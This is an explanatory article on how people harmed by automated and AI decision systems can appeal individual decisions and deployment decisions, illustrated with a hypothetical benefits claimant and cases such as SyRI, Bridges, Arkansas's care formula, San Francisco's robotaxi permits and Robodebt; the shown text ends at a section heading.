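# How people harmed by AI systems can appeal against the decision to deploy them

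## What exactly is being appealed?

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. A person harmed by such a system can sometimes appeal, which means asking someone with the power to change a decision to reconsider it. Most appeal rights cover only the result that person received, not the organisation's choice to use the system at all.

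Suppose a city buys software that scores every benefit claim for likely fraud. When a score passes a set level, the city stops the payment and opens an inquiry. Ines, who claims housing benefit, loses her March payment because the software matched her to the earnings of someone with a similar name. She wants that payment. Several neighbours tell her they lost payments the same way, so she also wants the city to switch the software off.

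The stopped payment is an *individual decision*, a result that the system produces, or helps to produce, about one person or item. The choice to use the software is a *deployment decision*, which includes putting a system into use, extending it and keeping it running. If the city hears in April about the mismatched earnings and carries on, it has made a new deployment decision, even if no official wrote it down. The city is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on people, as distinct from the developer that built it.

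Some harms involve no decision about an individual. *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software company Nabla tested a healthcare chatbot that recommended suicide to a mock patient who asked about it. Nabla never meant that version for real patients. If a hospital had used it, a harmed patient could have appealed only the hospital's choice to deploy it, because there would have been no individual decision to reverse.

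### How the two decisions come apart

American administrative law developed separate procedures for individual rulings and general rules. According to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a person facing an individual ruling gets notice and a hearing, while an agency making a general rule invites broad public participation. Automated systems combine the two kinds of decision. If a programmer tells the city's software to flag anyone whose declared income differs from tax records by more than ten per cent, that instruction is a rule for every claimant, but Ines encounters it only as a decision about her.

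*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers definitions that make the gap precise. Let $y$ be the fact that the deployer wants to know but cannot observe, which here is whether a claim is fraudulent (1) or honest (0). A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches $y$. The deployer can observe only features $x$, such as income and address, which give some probability $p(x)$ of fraud, and it chooses a threshold $\tau$ above which it will act. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it applies the threshold to the true probability and the true features. In practice, the city uses an estimated model $\hat{p}$ and whatever data $\tilde{x}$ the office has on file, and stops the payment when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$.

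Ines can object on both counts. She is honest, and the software would not have flagged her if it had her real earnings on file. Suppose instead that the city's data and model are both perfect, and it sets the threshold $\tau$ at 0.6. Of the claimants whose probability of fraud is 0.7, three in ten are honest, and the city stops their payments anyway. Each of these honest claimants should win an appeal by proving their honesty, even though the software did exactly what the city chose to have it do. If they object to the city's choice, they are objecting to the threshold. Freiesleben and his co-authors set such objections aside because they concern the deployer's own norms and not its beliefs about one person. In an appeal against deployment, they are among the main objections.

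Appealing a deployment also requires different evidence from appealing a single decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes "justification", which asks whether using a model on everyone is defensible, from getting one past decision revoked. Justification depends on the model's track record, its fairness, and whether it measures the right thing (a model that predicts health costs may be a poor guide to health needs). Ordinary people cannot be expected to run those tests, so the burden of proof falls on developers and decision-making authorities, whereas someone contesting her own result has to find the error herself.

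A model that performs equally well across demographic groups may still discriminate against one person, as Huang and Grote point out, and a model that harms a group may not harm every member. So good average accuracy doesn't refute Ines's complaint, and her winning is only weak evidence against the software.

### Appeals, complaints, lawsuits and campaigns

Ines could complain to an ombudsman, who might investigate and criticise the city without changing her payment. She could sue for damages, for instance to cover the rent arrears, and win compensation without overturning the decision or stopping the city from using the software. Here, a request counts as an appeal, whatever the form calls it, if it asks a senior official, tribunal or court with the power to change the decision to reconsider it.

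*Contestation* is broader than appeal and covers any explicit challenge to an AI system or its results, including campaigns. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real cases, excluding manifestos and general online discussion because these made no actionable demand of a particular organisation. People challenged single outputs, a system's design, the institution behind it, and whether AI should be used in a given setting at all. Challenges typically began with a concrete harm and then widened. British students used public protest to get the government to withdraw the algorithm that graded their A-level exams in 2020. In other cases, Pi and colleagues found that officials granted exceptions to individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm, as also happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

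### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

Computer scientists have put far more work into a related idea, *algorithmic recourse*, which is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things about herself that she can control. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have earned her an interview. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that people can make long plans only if they know how to overcome a refusal. For example, a family's plan might depend on a loan to buy the car that a parent needs to get to work.

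Recourse takes the decision to be correct. Contestation starts from the suspicion that it is wrong. Telling Ines that her payments would resume if her earnings were lower is useless when the earnings belong to someone else. What she needs is evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds that should move a deployer on its own principles:

- The file contains a false fact about her, and correcting it would change the result.
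- The deployer ignored some further fact that would overrule the prediction.
- Other models, with equally good empirical and theoretical support, disagree about her.

The last kind affects other claimants as well as her. If equally good models disagree about thousands of claimants, who loses a payment depends partly on which model the city happened to buy.

A single explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Huang and Grote note that recourse needs features a person can change, while the features most useful for proving discrimination, such as race or age, are mostly ones people can't change. Recourse also assumes that the deployer is cooperating, but in a dispute the deployer has an interest in choosing the explanation least damaging to itself. For example, it may truthfully tell an applicant that he would have got the interview if he had worked another year, even though he would also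 have got it if he had been white.

For the deployment decision recourse does nothing, since it asks each person to adapt to the system.

### Six features of an appeal

Courts, regulators, platforms and churches use very different terms for appeals, but six questions let us compare their procedures. The answers for Ines's payment are quite different from those for the city's software.

| Feature | Appeal over the payment | Appeal over the software |
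|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal? | Ines | Perhaps Ines, perhaps a claimants' association, perhaps nobody |
| To whom? | A benefits officer, then a tribunal | A court, a regulator or the city council |
| On what grounds? | Her claim was honest, or her file was wrong | The city had no legal power to use it, or it makes too many errors |
| On what record? | Her file and the reason for the flag | Test results, the contract, error counts, earlier appeals |
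| What happens meanwhile? | Her payment stays stopped or resumes | The software keeps running or pauses for everyone |
| With what remedy? | The city pays her | The city changes, limits or withdraws the software and reopens old cases |

*Standing* is the right to bring a particular appeal, and the test for it varies between legal systems. The available grounds depend mainly on the type of review. In *merits review*, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can replace it, while *legality review* covers only whether the decision was lawfully made. A city can lawfully buy bad software, so a claimant who gets only legality review may prove that the software is bad and still lose.

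The *record* means the documents and data that show what the deployer decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. The record of a deployment decision has to include more than the logs of one case. *Interim suspension* is an order or rule that stops a decision from taking effect while the appeal is pending. Suspending a decision about one payment is a small burden on the city compared with suspending the whole system.

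### The case for appeal rights

The simplest argument for appeals is that they catch mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) applies Richard Posner's economic version of this argument to AI in the courts. In Posner's view, a good procedure minimizes the sum of the harm done by wrong decisions and the direct cost of the procedure in time and salaries. Automation can increase that harm because one flaw in a widely used tool affects many people at once. Ronald Dworkin argues instead that a person with the law on her side has a right to win even if society is worse off as a result, but she has no right to the most accurate procedure that money could buy.

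Appeals may also expose faults in the system as a whole. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) make this argument about government decisions in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that this can save money in the long run. Experts who took part in the research for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on public-sector AI, were more doubtful. They thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests, and that collective ones such as class actions work better against patterns of decisions. The two views are compatible, since ten successful appeals over mismatched earnings can point to a fault in the matching rule, but someone has to count them and have the authority to change the rule.

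A second group of arguments is based on the value of the hearing itself. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should supplement its system-wide regulation with an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They write that such a right gives "a form of respect to individual people in the system". They place possible designs on two scales, one from precise rules to open standards and the other from procedural guarantees to substantive rights.

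The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind found that people value a fair procedure independently of its outcome, Metikoš and van Domselaar report. One influential explanation is that people infer from how an authority treats them whether they count as members of the community. Tyler also found that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when the authority gives them reasons they can follow. But acceptance doesn't show that the underlying system is sound, since a city could hold courteous hearings for years while still using a faulty matching rule.

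Another argument concerns power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone cannot convince the people subject to a system that its authority is rightful. They also need to know who made the rules, to hear reasons, and to have an impartial "second look" with remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. This argument applies most directly to the decision to deploy, though the argument from error correction applies too. The argument from dignity fits less well, because a hearing about Ines's own file respects her as an individual, whereas a say over software that scores everyone is closer to a political right.

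### The case against

Cost is the most obvious objection, and even Kaminski and Urban concede that making AI contestable might make it unwieldy to use. Staff must write explanations and hear cases, and developers may charge more for disclosing how their products work. On Posner's reasoning, small disputes may not be worth the expense, but small losses add up. Suppose the city wrongly stops 1,000 payments a year and a proper review costs $300. Reviewing every case would cost $300,000 a year and would not prevent the next year's 1,000 errors. One review of the matching rule could cost far more than any single appeal and still cost less than reviewing every case.

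Who is hurt by a slow appeal depends on whether the software stays in use. If every appeal suspended it, a weak appeal could deprive the city of a useful tool for months, but if none did, claimants would remain subject to it while they waited. Pi and colleagues describe an organisation that appealed against regulatory fines and continued the contested practice during the appeal.

Deployers also worry about gaming, meaning that people who learn how a system works may learn to fool it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse, which works through features relevant to the decision, from manipulation, such as faking a smile because a video-interview tool rewards smiling. *The Right to Game AI-Systems* (2025), a deliberately speculative proposal, defends gaming as legitimate in high-stakes fields such as insurance, health and welfare. Even if gaming is a problem, it is a weaker objection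 to appeals than to recourse. Ines is disputing a decision whose inputs are already fixed, and publishing the software's error rate wouldn't show anyone how to fool it, though publishing the exact threshold and the list of variables might.

The last objection is that appeal rights achieve too little. Most claimants and their lawyers cannot audit a model. When Australia proposed contestability as a principle for AI, people who made submissions to the government generally supported it, according to the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, but many questioned its usefulness because nobody could enforce it. Metikoš and van Domselaar set out the case of critics of "procedural fetishism", who go further and warn that a right to an explanation can make an undeserving system look respectable. Kaminski and Urban reply that procedural rights don't solve everything but have value of their own. That is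 a fair defence of Ines's hearing, but it does less for the neighbour who never appealed and whose next claim goes through the same software.

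## How can courts review a public body's decision to use or license an AI system?

Courts mostly review whether a public body's decision was lawful, so a lawyer who wants to stop a city from using fraud-detection software has to identify a legal duty that the city broke in adopting or running it. For example, the city may have lacked the power to act, skipped a required procedure or given reasons that don't fit the evidence.

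The lawyer can argue that stopping Ines's payment was unlawful because the rule behind it was unlawful. If the city never had the power to match benefit claims against tax records, Ines should get her money, and so should everyone else whom the software flagged that way. Or she can directly challenge the city's decision to adopt the software. The judge can cancel only the decision on Ines's payment, which leaves the software running, though other claimants can cite the ruling. The judge can also stop the software for everyone by cancelling the rule or forbidding the city to apply it.

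### Finding a decision that an American court will review

Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a person can generally challenge only "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the action has legal consequences. Stopping someone's payments easily meets that test, but adopting software often doesn't, because signing a contract with a vendor changes nobody's legal rights until officials start using the product. A claimant also can't challenge a whole programme at once, because the Court held in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990) that a challenge must target a specific, identifiable action. Lawyers therefore look for a regulation, manual or permit to challenge. States have their own versions of these rules, and state law governed both of the American cases below.

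Once there is something to review, the judge asks whether it was "arbitrary and capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), federal regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives a reason that contradicts its own evidence. For example, an agency would probably lose if it had test results showing that its software confuses people with similar names and adopted the software without discussing them. It would have a much better chance if it had discussed the results and concluded that the savings justified the errors.

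Agencies must also consult the public before they make a binding rule, by publishing a proposal, taking comments and answering the serious ones. Internal procedures and statements of policy are exempt, so the parties in court often argue about whether a formula is a binding rule. A formula that fixes how many hours of care someone receives looks like one, but a score that only prompts an official to open a file is easier to defend as internal procedure.

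### Due process and an automated benefit cut

The US Constitution adds a protection that no agency can draft its way around. Government may not deprive a person of property, which includes a benefit she is legally entitled to, without due process. How much process is enough depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge objected that officials had ended his disability payments before giving him a hearing. He lost, but judges still use the three factors that the Court weighed:

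- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the present procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

Suppose Ines's city is American, and its software stops 4,000 payments a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, with no warning to the claimant. Her interest is strong because she pays her rent from the benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, since the recipient may have nothing else to live on. The risk of error is one in four. As a safeguard, an official could phone each claimant and wait a week for payslips. If each call costs $15 and the calls catch half the errors, the city spends $60,000 to prevent 500 wrongful stops. It also pays an extra week's benefit of $200 to each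 of the 3,000 people who weren't entitled to it, and will recover only part of that $600,000. The third factor, the burden on the city, therefore carries some weight, but Ines's dependence on the money would probably decide the case.

The Court in *Mathews* measured the risk of error across cases in general, so the software's error rate matters even in a claim about one payment. But a judge who finds for Ines will usually order only better notice or an earlier hearing, which the city can provide while keeping the software. A due process claim can challenge the use of the software itself when the system makes a fair hearing impossible, for instance because nobody can explain a score to the person it hurts. Teachers in Houston and Medicaid recipients in Idaho made this argument about formulas they could not check.

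### What a British official has to find out

In the United Kingdom, judges developed most of the grounds of review themselves. One ground, *illegality*, means that a body exceeded or misunderstood its powers. *Decision making machines* (2026), a briefing for public lawyers by Cornerstone Barristers, lists possible challenges to AI-generated decisions. These include unlawful delegation, where an official hands over a decision that the law assigned to them, and fettering of discretion, where the official treats the output as binding and stops considering exceptions.

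A decision is *irrational* if no reasonable authority could have made it. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after a 1947 case. Claimants seldom meet it, but four working mothers did in *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020). The automated calculation for Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, counted two monthly salaries in one month whenever an employer paid early because of a weekend or holiday, which made the women's benefit payments swing up and down. The Court of Appeal held that the minister's refusal to fix this was irrational, although the department had argued that changing the automated system would be costly.

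Public bodies must also meet the *public sector equality duty* in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality when they make policy. The duty governs how they decide but doesn't require a particular result.

Of the grounds for review, the *Tameside* duty to inquire has the most room to develop. It requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer the legal question in front of them. The duty comes from a 1976 case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. An education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he thought it had too little time to select pupils for them, especially since teachers were refusing to help. The Lords ruled against him because he had never found out whether the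 council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this to officials who act on an AI recommendation. He argues that reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should go deeper the more the official relies on the output. The argument fills a gap, because the British safeguards for automated decisions, in force since February 2026, don't cover decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved. If an officer had approved the stop on Ines's payment after reading the software's flag, a court could ask what the officer, or the city on his behalf, knew about how often such flags are wrong.

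The obstacle is that courts enforce the duty lightly. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. A judge steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading administrative law textbook, doubts that this is enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes so central that deciding without it is irrational. That seems right for an official who approves nearly everything the software flags, but it helps less against one who says the score was only one thing he considered.

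Such an official may be wrong about their own reasoning. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's cue instead of looking for information *automation bias*. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a 2023 article, several principles of judicial review could apply to this bias, but no court had yet applied them to it. There are some signs that judges will demand more inquiry when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent ruling that placed a more onerous duty on the home secretary in certain decisions to detain migrants.

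### Arkansas: a formula without a rulemaking

Arkansas uses the public health programme Medicaid to pay for carers who help disabled people on low incomes at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and allotted hours to each group. People with profound physical disabilities sued, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent.

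Their lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas argued that the department had adopted the formula without giving the public proper notice. A trial judge issued a temporary restraining order, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) because the claimants were likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm in the meantime. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the case also revealed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which the state had not noticed.

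On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for the claimants and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The same week, the department got legislators' approval for an emergency rule that would have let it use the algorithm again immediately. Griffen blocked that rule too, reasoning that recipients would otherwise lose hours of care before they had any chance to comment, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. He also held the department in contempt, according to the Associated Press (2018).

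The state supreme court later overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented the circuit court's May 14 order" by going to the legislature, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. From 2019, Arkansas instead used an assessment tool from the contractor Optum and a published schedule of time for each care task. The claimants had got rid of the earlier formula but had not won back the system before it, in which a nurse decided.

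### The Netherlands: a law that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from many public bodies and produced reports on people officials might want to investigate. The Hague District Court (2020) heard a claim from two individuals and five organisations, including a lawyers' human rights committee and a national council of welfare clients.

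The claimants challenged the legislation that authorised SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, so they didn't have to prove that it had misjudged anyone. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a binding treaty. The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the people affected nor the court could check how the system worked, and the law contained too few safeguards to make up for that. The court declared the provisions non-binding, which removed SyRI's legal basis throughout the country.

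According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal, but it went back to parliament, and in 2024 the Dutch senate approved an act on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, some of which include private companies. The act took effect in 2025. Opponents call it "Super SyRI", while supporters point to safeguards that SyRI lacked, such as committees that advise on whether an analysis is lawful.

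### Facial recognition in Cardiff and London

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked past police facial recognition cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. South Wales Police were comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and deleting those that didn't match. Over about 50 deployments they may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges challenged the use of the system itself, though nobody had stopped him or wrongly matched him. In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds.

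The judges held that the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", because police policies set no clear limits on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. They also found the force's data protection impact assessment deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the police were respecting Article 8.

The equality ground is the most useful for cases about other AI systems. The police had never tested whether the software made more mistakes with women or with ethnic minorities. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and found that 98.5 per cent of the false ones concerned white people. He took this as evidence against bias, but it can't be judged without knowing the ethnic makeup of the crowd. If only 0.5 per cent of the crowd was not white, that group received almost three times its share of false alerts.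 If 10 per cent was not white, the group received far less than its share. The police could not know which, because they deleted the faces that did not match. The manufacturer would not release its training data, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal thought that understandable, but held that the equality duty belongs to the public body, which cannot delegate it to a vendor. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy the duty either, since people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

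Bridges won because the police hadn't tried to find out whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and the judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. A *Tameside* claim on the same facts would have been harder, since the police could have answered that a reasonable force might think it knew enough. The equality duty also lasts as long as a body uses a system, so a force can't defend itself by saying that the risk was unknown at the start.

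He lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. His lawyers asked the judges to count everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges refused, partly because his claim concerned two deployments and their effect on him, and partly because they considered that a negligible effect does not become serious by happening to many people. This reasoning makes it harder to appeal against a deployment, since the whole objection is often its scale. The judges left open the possibility that a challenge to a general policy might be different.

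The court's only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides had agreed was enough. South Wales Police did not appeal. They and the Metropolitan Police in London commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 the laboratory found no significant difference in accuracy between demographic groups at the setting the police were using, but it found differences at lower settings. The ruling therefore led to new evidence, which helped the police continue using the system.

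London's police also rewrote their policy, and the next big case challenged it. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the cameras matched him to his brother. The officers threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

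Unlike the Welsh policy, the new one sets criteria for watchlists and limits where police may use the cameras. They may use them only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or on specific intelligence about a wanted person. To identify hotspots, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one on three years of crime data, and those in the top quarter of their local police area qualify (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). The claimants argued that this method, with an allowance for "operational experience", still let officers use the cameras nearly anywhere busy. The High Court disagreed. It refused to admit expert reports on how much of the city the policy covered and how well the cameras worked, because neither was relevant to whether the policy was lawful, and it stressed that it was not concerned with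 the merits of the technology.

Much of this followed from how the claimants argued the case. They did not contend that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty, the ground that had worked for Bridges. Page calls that a missed opportunity. He also points out that the judges declined to consider permanent cameras, dismissing the issue as speculation. By October, however, the Metropolitan Police was planning permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in the London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

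Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch asks for money to fund the case in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). The government has also promised a statute. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would have to use the cameras proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and independent testers would check for bias. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, which would go further than anything Bridges obtained.

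### San Francisco and the driverless taxis

In Arkansas, The Hague and Cardiff, people challenged a public body's own use of a system. San Francisco challenged a regulator for letting private companies use one. Its challenge is the clearest example of an appeal against a deployment decision itself. Driverless taxis in California need permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities do not license driverless taxis.

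When a company applies to the commission, anyone may file an objection, called a protest, but only on limited grounds, such as that the application breaks the law or a commission order, or contains material errors. A protest cannot reopen a matter that the commission has already settled, and it settled the basic design of its permit scheme in 2020.

In late 2022, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, applied to the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. The city's transport agencies objected, asking the commission to expand the service in steps and collect more data. Driverless cars had been blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews, and by August 2023 the fire department had counted 55 such incidents that year. The commission approved both permits on 10 August by three votes to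 one. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted for approval, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed they had the potential to make roads safer.

The city asked the commission to suspend its approval, then to rehear the case, and in December 2023 challenged Waymo's permit in the state Court of Appeal. State law makes such a challenge difficult. An objector must ask the commission for a rehearing before going to court, and neither step suspends a permit already in force unless the commission or court orders it. The lawsuit did not stop Waymo from operating. The judges decide whether the commission followed the law and had substantial evidence for its findings, but they may not hold a new trial or weigh the evidence for themselves.

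The DMV took Cruise's cars off the road in a separate process. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. San Francisco had warned of danger in general, but the DMV had the power to suspend the permits immediately and used it after someone was badly hurt.

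The commission has kept the same approach since. In March 2024 its staff let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, despite protests from local governments in both regions. A bill to give cities their own power over driverless taxis failed in the legislature that year. The legislature did pass a law that lets police issue a notice to the company, from July 2026, when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also lets emergency crews order a fleet out of an area. These powers address some of the firefighters' complaints, but the state still decides whether to license the service.

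### Do procedural wins last?

Critics of judicial review say that judges defer to agencies on technical questions, and that an agency that loses on procedure can redo the procedure and readopt the system. They are largely right about deference. The London judges turned away evidence about whether the cameras work, and California law kept judges from considering the safety evidence. Even in *Bridges*, the court would not choose between the rival experts on bias. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), US federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still largely defer on facts and technical predictions, which are the main issues in most disputes about AI systems. Judges are tougher on an agency that never gathered the facts, as they were with South Wales Police.

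Whether a public body readopts a system after losing in court seems to depend on how hard it is to supply what was missing. British police lacked clear rules about where they could use facial recognition cameras and whom they could look for, and a police force can write those rules itself. London's did, and its use of the cameras grew. Arkansas had not held a public consultation on its formula for allocating home care, a step that takes months and requires officials to defend the formula to the people it hurts. The state's human services department tried to skip the consultation, failed, and ended up with another method. The Dutch government needed a new act of parliament, which took four years to get.

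Such a delay has value even if the system eventually returns. A disabled person in Arkansas who kept her care hours for another year could get out of bed during that year. But these are well-known cases, chosen by lawyers who thought they could win, so they can't show how often such claims succeed. Most people harmed by an automated system never go before a judge. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law on AI is so patchy that some of them will have no redress.

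## Why can people win their appeals while the system keeps running?

Most people who contest an automated decision about a benefit first go to a tribunal rather than a court. A tribunal is cheap and usually offers merits review, but it normally rules on one case at a time, so Ines could get her payment back while the software kept running. In Australia, tribunal members ruled against one automated scheme hundreds of times, yet it ran for more than four years.

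### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the annual totals employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person didn't reply, or sent too little evidence, the software divided the tax office total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each one (Justice Murphy, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021).

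Dan is a hypothetical student, and the figures here are invented and simplified. He works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year at $1,600 a fortnight, earning $20,800 in total. He then goes back to university and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. Under the rules, he can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each additional dollar.

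The software divides $20,800 by 26 and gets $800 a fortnight. On that income Dan's benefit should have been 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = $150, so he appears to have received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or $4,550. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $5,005, although he actually owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Officials had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt it was automatic, and people had to disprove the result with evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier, according to extracts from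 the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The department had warning that most debts would probably be wrong. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond to its attempts to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, and the department used averaging when people did not respond. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had also advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

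By the time averaging stopped in November 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by seizing tax refunds.

### Hundreds of rulings, one debt at a time

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and part-time member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that a debt calculated by averaging annual income was unlawful. He reasoned that entitlement depended on a person's actual income each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show. He ruled the same way four more times that year. Murphy found that the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017.

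The final count was far higher. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission on Robodebt, found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. (The minister responsible later told parliament it was 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might have ruled it out. People therefore won about 79 per cent of these cases, but there was only roughly one successful case for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

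Hardly anyone outside the government could have known about the rulings, because the tribunal's first tier heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. A case became public only if someone appealed to the second tier. Claimants who had just won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. Holmes found that this "shielded" the Department of Social Services from publicity. A ruling on one person's debt also did not bind officials in the next case, and the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning". A department that disagrees with a tribunal is supposed to appeal. As Murphy wrote, the government could have spared people great hardship by following the rulings or asking a court to settle the question.

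Officials' ignorance of tribunal rulings explains only part of this. The official who managed the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key ruling, and that even a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). But in 2018 an article by Carney and another tribunal ruling prompted the Department of Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which concluded in a draft that averaging was impermissible. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. Holmes also found that the two departments had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Better tracking of tribunal decisions won't stop a programme that so many officials want to continue.

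### The case that the government could not make disappear

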